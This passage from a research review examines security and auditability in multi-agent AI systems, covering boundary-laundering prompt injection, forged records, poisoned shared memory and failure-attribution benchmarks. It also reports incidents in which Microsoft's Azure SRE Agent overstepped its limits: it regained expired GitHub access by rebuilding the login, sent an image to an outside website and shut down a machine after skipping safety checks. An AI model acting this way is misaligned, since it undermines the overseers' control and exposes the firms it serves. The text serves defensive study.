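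A firm may also be able to keep the cheap model as the reader and change what it passes on. In a test with 40 facts, the usual delegation led to 15 errors. Adding a verifier that required the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and adding one that was only told the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be due to chance. The orchestrator made no errors when it had to read the record itself, but the firm would then pay for the strong model to do the reading too. Before relying on a verifier told to expect unreliable files, a firm would also want to know how often it rejects genuine corrections.

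Quoting the record is a security risk because the quotation may contain malicious instructions. A form with fixed fields keeps those instructions out but also removes the context that might expose a forgery. Using software to check account numbers against contracts avoids this tradeoff.

### When outside text becomes an instruction

The successful forgeries were false records that contained no instructions. If outside text contains an instruction, the next agent has to be able to identify the instruction as coming from outside. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied this with CaMeL, which uses separate models to plan and to read outside text. The planning model writes a short program before any outside data arrives, so the data can't add a new action to the program.

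CaMeL's protection works within one agent but can fail when agents pass messages to each other. In one demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One agent reads the applicant database, an orchestrator has the data summarised, and a third agent sends messages. An attacker has hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. All three agents use CaMeL, and the instruction doesn't change the first two agents' plans. But the orchestrator includes the summary in its request to the third agent, whose planning model treats the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent sends the Slack message and then emails the data to the attacker.

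Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they prove that it is hard to avoid by protecting agents one at a time. If an agent can both read outside data and call a second agent, some legitimate request will make it read the data and then use what it read to write the second agent's instructions, so the second agent's plan depends on outside text. If the agent that reads the data can't call other agents, the agent above it can still put its answer into another request. The problem therefore exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, provided the agents are flexible enough to accept these requests.

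The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction that the receiving agent's planning model can read and data that the model can refer to by name but can't see. For example, the instruction might be to send the enclosed content to the enclosed recipient. The software that runs the plans rejects any instruction whose wording depends on a tool's output. Each piece of data also keeps a label recording its origin, so a later agent can apply rules about where the data may go.

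The researchers measured the effect on MultiAgentDojo, their divided version of AgentDojo. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with the attackers' goals to make 949 attacked tasks. They ran these tasks with each of five models under each form of protection.

| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent protected separately | Labels carried between agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
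| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two small rates in the middle column amount to only about nine successful attacks, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how often the gap matters in practice. The demonstration and the proof are better evidence that the gap exists.

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attack attempts without any protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues don't call it immune. They cite a large public competition in which people adapted their attacks and had some success against every frontier model tested. Even for the benchmark's fixed attacks, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

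The protection makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately reduced the share of tasks solved by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Carrying labels between agents lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Most of the loss came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. In some cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the right machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the agent above it continued as if nothing had changed.

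The current software also misses some dependencies between data and instructions, and the guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each sub-agent has one parent. Nor does the guarantee ensure that the data is true. On the invoice desk, multi-CaMeL would prevent an email from adding a second payment to the paying agent's plan, but a false account number would still reach that agent as data unless the firm added a rule against paying accounts whose numbers came only from an email.

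### Misplaced trust in another agent

An agent may also believe or obey a message simply because another agent sent it. In a small comparison, Wang and Mannby gave agents the same false report in two ways. The agents accepted it in 102 of 120 cases when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, and in 18 of 39 when it arrived as a message from a peer.

A model that resists one kind of false message may accept another. In simulations with 18 models, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a correct answer to a wrong one in every trial with a forged document, but never when another agent only asserted the wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so 8% of the time with the forged document and 51% of the time with the assertion. Across the 18 models, those that resisted one were generally more likely to accept the other, so a firm can't rely on a single test.

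Wang and Mannby also tested five models that combined reports from other agents. When an attacker had misled the reporting agent, these models repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. This is not very surprising, because they saw only the report. When the researchers also supplied the original source, none of the five made an error in 780 trials, although the reporting agents were still wrong.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a wider range of attacks on a team of six agents they built to analyse financial documents. They tried 14 attacks, 50 times each, and counted an attempt as successful if an agent did something outside its role. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, grouped by where they entered the system.

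| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions in the prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters on everything entering or leaving an agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Separate tool permissions for each agent | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
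| Monitoring for unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Separate permissions did not reduce attacks through messages. They prevented agents from using tools outside their roles, but an agent can still do harm with the tools it has, for example by approving a document it should have rejected. A firm that divides work and permissions among agents therefore still needs some control over what they send one another.

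The benefit of signed messages is harder to interpret. A signature can expose a message from an impostor, but an agent that an attacker has misled can still sign its own false report. Paul and Nandy combined signatures with a record of each message's origin, so the record may account for much of the benefit. Oddly, their filters checked every message between agents but left the success rate for those messages at exactly 31%.

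According to Paul and Nandy, the four defences together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The figures in the last row, weighted by the number of attacks in each group, average only about 3.2%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all several generations old, and each rate is the highest among the three models. The results are more useful for comparing the defences than for estimating the risk with current models.

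Asking a second agent for its opinion may add less protection than it seems to. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On the invoice desk, shared errors like these would raise q, the chance that a false form gets past the later agents.

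### False information in shared memory

Agents can mislead each other without sending a message. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a contact list of 93 people that didn't exist. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name. Agents that found the file took it as proof that the list was real, and the four spent days searching for the list even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the mistake from spreading.

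Stopping the agent that made the first mistake may come too late. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a smart-home service whose assistant read a faulty schedule and stored it in memory. The alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, 15 of 81 tasks depended on the bad data, and the system had sent seven wrong commands to a lamp. Without intervention, it sent 13 more. Blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of these, because the assistant was already using the copy in its memory.

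Airlock, an addition to the software that runs the agents, records what each agent reads and writes. When an alarm identifies a faulty output, Airlock follows the record forward to find everything that used that output. It can then impose a full quarantine, which pauses all the affected tasks and blocks what they produce. It can instead make a selective cut, which looks for the least disruptive set of tasks and permissions to block so that the bad data can't reach any protected action, such as a command to a device. The selective cut counts only blocks that should take effect before the action happens.

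The researchers compared Airlock with the controls in two common tools for building agent systems, Google's A2A and LangGraph. These tests used scripted workers instead of language models so that every system faced the same fault. The last column shows the median amount of unaffected work that finished without having to start again.

| Response to the alarm | Runs with no harmful action afterwards | Healthy work kept |
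| --- | --- | --- |
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier state and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

When compared on the same tasks, the two forms of Airlock kept similar amounts of work. The selective cut did clearly better only when the fault spread very widely, keeping 100% of the healthy work while the quarantine kept 54%.

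Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 trials in which language models prepared real meeting rooms from a shared calendar. In every run with a corrupted booking, the model that read the booking accepted it. Without Airlock, the agents went on to send wrong commands and post wrong announcements, but with it they did neither after the alarm. When the fault began with the main planner, the quarantine silenced an assistant that answered questions about the day, while the selective cut let it answer five of six questions correctly.

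Containing the damage did not repair the assistant's memory. In the smart-home tests with a late alarm, the assistant gave no correct answers under any strategy. The selective cut let it keep replying, but about 33 replies per run still relied on the faulty schedule. To repair the memory, an operator would have to find and remove the bad entry and everything the assistant had derived from it.

Airlock also needs someone or something to raise the alarm. Its own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or time limit, but a plausible false account number would violate neither. The tests did not include an attacker who tried to evade the system. When the researchers spread a team of 63 agents over 63 logical sites, the central record fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided harmful actions after the alarm. Airlock did not, however, report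 those faults as contained.

A general agent can also store false information in its memory, but a divided system adds the difficulty of finding every agent that has used it. Airlock's record makes it possible to find them, but only for data that passes through the software Airlock monitors.

### Leaks over internal channels

A system can disclose confidential information even when its final answer contains none. Suppose an email to the invoice desk mentions a supplier's medical problem as the reason for a late invoice. If the reading agent copies this into a note for the checking agent, the information also ends up in that agent's context and logs, where a filter on the final payment record would not detect it.

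Reid and colleagues attribute such leaks partly to training, in which models usually deal with one user at a time and don't learn to track who may know what. They cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings with several participants leaked private information in about 40% of tasks, despite explicit instructions to protect it. The tests show that models are bad at deciding what to leave out of a summary, but not whether a team of agents leaks more than a single agent with the same data.

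One way to reduce the risk is to give agents placeholders instead of the data itself. The paying agent could refer to "supplier account 12", for example, and ordinary software would insert the real account number after checking that the payment system is allowed to receive it. Reid and colleagues recommend this approach but give no figures on how well it works.

### Risks that lack measurements

In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, including 44 whose main purpose was to evaluate them. In 21 of the 44, a comparison with a single agent would have shown whether having several agents made an attack worse, but only six included one. The other 15 may show that an attack on a team works, but not that it works because the task was divided.

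The results are also hard to combine. Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate, but they count different things. One may count every message that misleads an agent, while another may count only the runs that end in a harmful action. So a rate of 31% for messages in one study and 13% for whole tasks in another doesn't mean the second system is safer.

Yang and colleagues found much more research on how attacks spread than on how to recover from them, particularly when false information remains in memories, files or newly created agents. They also found little direct evidence on attacks that gradually change a team's goals or exhaust a resource its agents share. Studies have examined leaks between agents, but few controlled tests have checked whether one agent can learn another's secrets indirectly, for example from how long the other takes to respond. Of the 44 evaluations,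 42 used a fixed set of agents, while real systems may add agents as they work.

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of how agent systems keep their parts separate. They found that researchers have studied attacks through user input and outside content more systematically than failures between agents or recovery from corrupted memory. They call for tests of whether information keeps its provenance when agents summarise or retrieve it. Haiku's 96 reports out of 180 are the result of one such test, which covered one model and one kind of forgery.

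Reid and colleagues add that companies rarely publish failures they discover internally, so there is little real-world evidence to compare with the experiments. Their interviews with Australian businesses in mid-2026 suggest that deliberately connected agents are still rare outside coding. Where companies do use specialist agents, one agent often hands the entire conversation to the next. This leaves little room for misunderstanding, but any malicious text in the conversation also reaches the next agent unchanged.

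## Studies of recorded runs and whether failures can be traced

A system of agents is auditable if, after a failure, an investigator can reconstruct what happened, find the decisive error, and name who authorised the harmful action. A firm may be able to do one of these without the others. For example, it may know that its payment agent sent €4,000 to the wrong account, but not which agent introduced the account number or who allowed the agents to pay accounts that appear in no contract.

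Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set stricter conditions in *Auditable Agents*. The record must include every important action in enough detail to reconstruct it, along with the retries, approvals and handoffs around it. An auditor must be able to tell from the record whether each action followed the rules, and to trace responsibility through every delegation. Nobody should be able to change the record unnoticed. A log can fail these conditions because of a single missing field, however many events it contains. If a person has to approve payments to new accounts but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell an approved payment from an unapproved one.

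Dividing work among narrow agents could make failures easier to investigate, because each agent keeps a short log about one kind of task. If the agents exchange forms with fixed fields, someone investigating a payment sent to the wrong account can compare a form with the email it was based on and see whether the account number was already wrong at that point. A general agent produces no such forms unless the harness makes it fill one in before each payment.

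A general agent's context holds the whole run in order, whereas in a divided system the cause of a failure may lie in one agent's context and its effect in another's. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call but not who started the task, so the auditor cannot trace responsibility to its source.

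### Labelling what went wrong

In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo published MAST, an early taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. They derived 14 kinds of failure from 150 recorded runs, refining the definitions until independent annotators largely agreed. They then used a language model to label more runs. The 14 kinds fall into three groups. Problems of system design, such as agents ignoring their instructions or repeating steps, made up a little over 40% of the failures. Poor coordination, such as withholding information from another agent, accounted for about a third. The rest were verification failures, such as stopping too early or checking a result badly.

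A single agent can also repeat a step or skip a check, but it cannot withhold information from another agent. However, the researchers labelled only systems with several agents, so the shares don't show whether a single agent would have failed less often on the same tasks.

The labels also don't establish causes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that the MAST researchers found verification failures "frequently even in successful runs". A skipped check in a failed run may therefore be unrelated to the failure. The paper proposes a stricter test, in which researchers restore the agent to a saved state, change one thing in its history and let it continue. If an email caused the general agent to pay a false account, the agent should no longer make the payment when the researchers change only that email.

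Larger collections of runs reveal more detailed types of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into six broad categories and 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broad categories but, on average, only 81% of the detailed labels. Samples of 500 contained 95%. The rarest labels included misread tool outputs and poor sharing of information. A firm that reads a few dozen of its own failed runs can probably learn its main kinds of failure but may miss a rare and expensive one.

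### Finding the agent and the step

Another line of research tests methods for finding the error in a particular run. It began in 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Annotators identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Language models that processed the whole log at once identified the right agent in 51% to 54% of cases and the right step in about 13%, according to figures that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*.

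*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step, because an agent may act many times in a run. A method can therefore pick the wrong step and still identify the right agent. Accuracy at identifying the agent is useless for comparing a team with a general agent, since with only one agent the answer is always right.

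Methods for tracing failures have improved considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used information from earlier ones, mark suspicious steps and trace their effects, and then choose the decisive error. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, but a second agent missed a film when comparing two rankings, so the system answered that the rankings shared five films instead of six. The map connected all three steps, and the method correctly identified the comparison as the decisive error.

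| Benchmark and method | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, whole log at once, earlier model | 51–54% | about 13% |
| Who&When, whole log at once, GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When, DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, sample of 300 text runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

DeFA scored highest of the eight methods that Deng and colleagues compared on Who&When, both at identifying the agent responsible for a failure and at identifying the step where it occurred. The new method contributed much more to finding the step than the newer model did. DeFA still missed the exact step in almost half the runs, but it came within three steps in 72%.

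The last row of the table comes from a different kind of test. To build *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, researchers replayed successful runs up to a chosen point and then inserted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed, so they know what caused each failure.

High scores on inserted errors may not carry over to errors that agents make on their own. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier that compares the words and letter sequences in each step of a run. It found the exact step where the error occurred in 91% of the text runs in Who&When Pro, but in only 27% of 218 natural failures from another benchmark. Inserted errors may leave telltale wording, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The runs with inserted errors averaged about six steps and the natural ones about 27, so the classifier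 had more steps to choose from in the natural runs. It also had far fewer natural failures to learn from.

### When investigators disagree

Human annotators often disagree with each other about where a natural failure began, and so do AI judges. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), three AI judges from different model families agreed exactly on only 3 of 57 runs, and two human annotators agreed on 15 of 30. Judges running on GPT-6 reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs that the researchers included as decoys.

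The researchers then tested some of the blamed steps by resuming runs from saved states. The chance of success had not fallen at 9 of the 12 steps blamed by a model and 5 of the 10 blamed by a person. The samples are small, but they suggest that a plausible explanation of a failure is often wrong. A score on a benchmark of natural failures also partly measures agreement with its annotators. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such benchmarks should accept several reasonable answers.

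Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers define the decisive error. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues also consider each agent's duties, so if a later agent was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't, they blame that agent. Suppose the reading agent on the invoice desk copies a false account number and the checking agent, whose job is to catch such errors, approves it. The reading agent is responsible under the first definition and the checking agent under the second, though the firm would do well to correct both.

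Someone has to notice a failure before anyone can trace it. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty multi-agent runs often finish without an error message, so on the invoice desk, the first sign might be a supplier's complaint.

### What the logs leave out

Chen and colleagues suspected that investigators were failing partly because Who&When contains only what agents wrote, not what they read. The researchers estimated that developers could not reliably explain at least 21% of its failures from those logs. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs with each agent's full input, its tool calls, and the instructions and design of the system. The table shows how well an AI investigator did when the researchers removed parts of this record.

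| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task, agents and system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Complete logs thus helped more with finding the step than with finding the agent. Letting the investigator rerun parts of the system raised its accuracy in finding the step only from 30% to 33%. The investigator had the correct answer to the original task, which a firm may not have. Without that answer, the version that could rerun parts of the system found the right step in 28% of cases.

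Early errors were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team. The investigator found the right step in 8% of failures that began in the first third of a run and 52% of those that began in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or assignment may show no effect until much later. In the other two systems they studied, accuracy changed little with where the error occurred.

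Missing provenance can also cause false alarms. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test in which AI auditors examined the same 100 recorded runs of company workflows. One workflow lost the record of where its information came from, and every auditor model that followed the full procedure reported problems even in runs the researchers had labelled clean.

Better logging need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs the record so that later changes can be detected. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, far less than a model usually takes to respond. But it records only which agent made the call and in which session, not the full chain of delegation. That chain matters more in a system of narrow agents, where the agent that acts is often not the one that received the original request.

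### Essay grading with three specialists and a chairman

*Specialists or Generalists?* (Idowu and Almasoud, 2026) compared a single grader with a team of agents on 450 school essays, using GPT-5.1 for both. In the team, separate agents marked content, structure and language, and only their instructions limited each one to its task. A chairman agent then set the final score, from 1 to 6, according to fixed rules. If any specialist gave a 1, the final score had to be 1, and if any gave a 2, it could be no higher than 3.

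With 12 example essays in the prompt, the team gave the same score as human graders on 257 essays, and the single agent did so on 243. The team correctly identified 22 of the 30 weakest essays, compared with 14 for the single agent, but the single agent did slightly better on middling ones. Without the examples, the single agent matched the human scores exactly more often overall. The team needed four model calls per essay instead of one.

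Idowu and Almasoud attribute the gain on weak essays to the chairman's rules. They didn't test a single agent that gives separate marks for content, structure and language and then applies the same rules, so their results don't show that separate agents were necessary.

They also argue that the team is "more auditable", but they did not measure this, for example by asking teachers to explain a score or find a deliberate grading error. The argument is still reasonable, because a teacher who questions a low score can see that the language agent gave the essay a 1, which forced the final score down to 1. However, the chairman is itself a language model that may misapply its rules, so the teacher also has to check its decision. Ordinary software could apply fixed rules without such errors and would make the fourth call unnecessary.

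### No test with the same fault in both designs

No published study appears to have put the same fault into single-agent and multi-agent versions of the same system and asked auditors to find it. TraceElephant comes closest because it includes failures from two multi-agent systems and one single agent. The table shows the results when the investigator could rerun parts of each system.

| System | Design | Failed runs | Right component | Right step |
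| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captain-Agent | Team assembled for each task | 85 | 68.2% | 32.9% |
| Magentic-One | Orchestrator with a fixed team | 91 | 68.1% | 33.0% |
| SWE-Agent | Single agent | 44 | 63.6% | 34.1% |

For the single agent, a component is a function such as planning or using tools. The investigator found the right step about equally often in all three systems, and the single agent's lead was less than one run. But the single agent, SWE-Agent, repaired software while the other two systems answered research questions, so differences between the tasks could hide an advantage for either design.

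The technique behind Who&When Pro would allow a fairer test. Researchers could run the same invoices through one agent and through three, insert the same false account number into successful runs of both designs, and measure how often and how quickly auditors find it. Both designs would need equally complete logs, because otherwise the test would compare logging practices instead of designs.

### What the logs need to explain a wrong payment

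If a supplier complained that the firm had paid its invoice into a stranger's account, an investigator would need the following records to explain the payment.

| Record | One general agent | Three narrow agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original message | The email and attachment exactly as they arrived | The same, linked to the form that the reading agent filled in |
| What the model read | Everything in its context when it made the payment | Each agent's full input, including the form as sent and as received |
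| Agent identity | The agent's credentials, model version and instructions | The same for each agent, with separate credentials |
| Delegated authority | Who allowed the agent to pay, up to what amount and to which accounts | The same, plus which agent approved this form and what the approval covered |
| Check against the contract | Which contract the agent opened and what it compared | The same for the checking agent, with its decision |
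| Payment | The request and the bank's response | The same, with one invoice number across all three logs |

With the general agent, the investigator would find the email, the contract and the payment request in a single log. The log may show that the agent read an instruction to use a new account and then paid that account, which would be strong circumstantial evidence that the instruction led to the payment. To test this, the firm could restore the agent's saved context, remove the instruction and run the agent again with the payment tool disconnected. It would need several runs with the instruction and several without it, because the model's outputs vary.

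With three agents, the investigator would start from the payment and use the invoice number to find the approved form. If the account number on the form matches the email but not the contract, the false number came in through the reading agent. The checking agent's log would then show whether it compared the account numbers or only the amounts. The explanation could also be easier to test, because the firm can correct one field on the form and rerun only the later agents.

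This works only if the investigator can connect the logs to each other. Without a shared invoice number, the investigator would have to match forms to payments by time and amount. If all three agents used the same login, the payment system's record would not show which one had acted. If the firm kept the forms but deleted the emails, the investigator could not tell whether the reading agent had copied a false number from an email or invented one.

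The log of actions in either design might not show who was responsible for a missing check. If the checking agent compared only the amounts because its instructions mentioned only amounts, it did what the firm told it to do. The firm would also need to keep each version of the instructions, with the name of the person who approved it.

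## What companies report from agents in use

Companies that run agents on real work have begun to publish what they changed and why. Their reports cover conditions that benchmarks leave out, such as unexpected questions from users and services that fail halfway through a job. The most detailed account comes from Microsoft, which built a large system of narrow agents and then dismantled most of it.

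### From fifty specialists to a few generalists

Azure SRE Agent maintains software that runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. When something fails, the agent reads logs, looks for the cause, and proposes or carries out a repair. *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent* (Mehta, 2025) describes how Microsoft's engineers arrived at its design.

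The engineers didn't trust the model at first, so they gave every action its own tool and every tool its own guardrails. Within two weeks the agent had more than 100 tools. It handled situations the engineers had foreseen but did badly on others. They then gave it two very broad tools, the command lines for Azure and Kubernetes (a system that runs software across many machines). These take up only two entries in the agent's list of tools, but an administrator can do almost anything with them.

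Next, the team divided the work among sub-agents that each specialised in one Azure service. An orchestrator passed each problem to a sub-agent, which could hand control to another, along with the context so far. The team wanted to keep each context short by loading only the tools one specialist needed, not to contain damage. The design worked well while it was small but failed once there were more than 50 sub-agents.

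Mehta describes four patterns of failure. Each sub-agent had information only about the few others it could call directly, so users were told the system couldn't help even when a suitable agent was three handoffs away. One sub-agent with a badly written prompt could disrupt every agent that used its output. Some agents passed a task back and forth without making progress. The specialists also failed on problems that crossed fields. A human Kubernetes engineer knows enough about networks to suspect a faulty route, but the sub-agents either stopped at the edge of their own field or kept investigating symptoms inside it.

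The agents almost always failed on problems that needed more than four handoffs. A small, constant failure rate at each handoff can't explain that. If each handoff worked 97% of the time, as in the earlier example, five in a row would work 86% of the time. For five to work only 10% of the time, each would have to fail more than a third of the time, which may have happened given all the loops and dead ends. But a problem that crosses five Azure services is probably hard for any agent, and Mehta doesn't report how the new design did on the same problems, so these results don't establish four handoffs as a general limit.

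The engineers merged the specialists into a few generalists with five core tools. They also moved specialist knowledge from the prompts into files that an agent opens when it needs them. Mehta reports that the system became more reliable. In one case, an agent investigated a failed deployment, found that the team had reached a usage limit, and filed a support request to raise it. The old system had no specialist for that service and no tool for support requests.

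The invoice desk would avoid most of these problems, because it has three agents and software carries the form between them in a fixed order. Nobody has to find the right agent, and no agent can send the work back in a loop. Tunnel vision could still occur, because a reading agent that sees only today's email has no reason to treat a new bank account as suspicious.

### How much the merger explains

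Mehta gives no figure for the effect of merging the agents, and the team made several other changes over the same months. It let the model analyse measurements by writing code, which eliminated what had been the largest source of failures. It also summarised long histories and kept the agent's plan as a checklist outside its context. Any of these changes could also have made a system of specialists more reliable.

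A later post, *The Agent that investigates itself* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026), does give a figure, but for a change made after the merger. On-call engineers judged that the agent's investigations addressed the real cause of unfamiliar incidents 75% of the time, up from 45%. The improvement came when the team gave the agent a workspace of ordinary files containing source code, instructions and notes from past investigations.

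According to the same post, the agent's best results before the change came from scenarios in which engineers had written the log queries in advance and built sub-agents by hand for known kinds of failure. The agent had no starting point for anything new. That is a serious weakness in a system that investigates outages, but it counts less against specialists in a job like paying invoices, which is much the same every day.

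Microsoft also kept dividing work. Mehta and Agarwal call the system a single generalist agent but describe it starting two sub-agents to investigate an alert about its own memory cache. One examined whether the alert made sense, and the other whether the cache had really got worse. Working separately saved space in the main context and kept one hypothesis from influencing the other. The work was divided according to what that investigation needed, rather than by Azure's list of services as before.

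Microsoft's headline results provide little evidence about either design. AbdulAziz (2026), in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, reports that the agent handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously inside Microsoft in nine months and saved over 50,000 developer hours. For one product group, the time needed to bring an incident under control fell to 3 minutes, against an average of 40.5 hours when people worked alone. The two figures probably don't cover equally difficult incidents, since people would normally handle the ones the agent couldn't resolve.

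### Moving the controls out of the agent's reach

Replacing a hundred tools with a command line makes an agent more capable and increases the damage it can do. According to Microsoft's documentation page *execute mitigations*, its agent can carry out any operation that the Azure command line offers. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, August 2026) explains how the team tried to limit the damage such an agent could do. The team redesigned the system because of four incidents, none of which involved an attacker.

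| What the agent did | What allowed it | Microsoft's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its access to GitHub expired, so it rebuilt the login procedure from its own source code, asked a researcher to complete the login and stored the new credentials | The harness ran on the same machine as the code the agent wrote | Run that code on a separate virtual machine and keep real credentials off it |
| It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test image to a free public website | Open access to the internet | Block outgoing connections by default |
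| It came across a login credential in a customer's code, repeated it in its report and kept a copy in memory, marked as not to be used | Secrets in tool outputs reached the model | Remove secrets from outputs first (an internal pilot in August) |
| It shut down a virtual machine after three of five safety checks, because the logging service had failed and the case resembled an earlier one | It used a route that the approval policy didn't cover | Require approval for every change, and build a separate guard to judge risk (unfinished in August) |

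Narrower agents would not obviously have prevented these incidents. An agent whose only job was to shut down unused machines would still have had the permission that caused the incident in the last row. Any agent with open internet access could have sent the image out. In the credential incident, having several agents made things worse because the secret spread to sub-agents as well as to memory and notes. But Microsoft doesn't say whether each incident involved general or specialized agents, so the incidents don't show that combining tasks in one agent was safe either.

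The redesigned system has four layers. The model's reasoning and the harness run in a trusted part, while any code the agent writes runs in a separate small virtual machine. The agent can install software and start programs freely inside that machine, but it can't inspect or change the harness, and its traffic passes through a boundary it doesn't control.

Real credentials stay outside the virtual machine. When a program inside it asks to log in somewhere, the program receives a placeholder. A proxy (software that relays the traffic) checks the request, then exchanges the placeholder for a real, short-lived credential. Each placeholder works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. If the agent has permission to change one branch of a software project, a stolen placeholder won't give access to another project.

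The third layer decides which actions need a person's approval. In August, Microsoft let the agent read without approval, required human approval for every change and blocked deletions. It wants to replace this with a guard outside the agent's reasoning that checks the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The guard could then let the agent restart a disposable test machine on fresh evidence, but would send an action to a person if a safety check were missing. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of the design.

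The last layer addresses the confused deputy problem. Many employees share one agent, so a junior user might get it to do something only an administrator may do. The system chooses the agent's tools, credentials and accessible memory based on who is asking. It restricts memory because a user could otherwise teach the agent a habit that takes effect later, in an administrator's session.

### General ability, narrow authority

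The result is close to a general agent with narrow authority. Its instructions, tools and the material it reads remain broad, but software limits each operation as the agent attempts it. Christodorescu and colleagues had pointed out that nobody can list a general agent's permissions in advance. Microsoft's proxy avoids part of that problem by evaluating each specific request when the agent makes it.

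A firm could treat its invoice desk the same way. One agent would read the emails and contracts, and the payment system would grant it a single-use permission to pay a set amount to the account in the contract. An attacker could not then redirect the payment by emailing a different account number. As in the expected-loss calculation, the protection comes from the check on the payment.

But the authority is broader than the design suggests. Microsoft recently found an action that was blocked through one tool but still possible through another. It also found that an outside tool server could expand what it offered after the team had approved it. The company publishes no attack success rate for the new design or count of the harmless actions it blocks. The documentation also describes an autonomous mode, which seems to conflict with a rule that every change needs approval, unless the two apply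 to different versions or settings.

People can also widen the agent's authority. According to Microsoft, an administrator can temporarily lend the agent their own permissions if it lacks permission for an action. The result records who did so, which would help an investigator. But a busy administrator may approve a bad request as readily as the researcher in the GitHub incident, who logged in when the agent asked and so gave it new credentials.

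Sub-agents do not divide the authority either. In *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories*, a practitioner's account from October, msandbu (2026) notes that an agent's sub-agents share its identity, although a user can set them to work autonomously or wait for review. The shared identity makes changes harder to trace, and labelling a sub-agent "networking" does not prevent it from accessing databases. This example shows that a vendor can offer specialised agents without giving each its own login, but one product can't show how common shared credentials are.

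### Anthropic's 90% gain and its later advice

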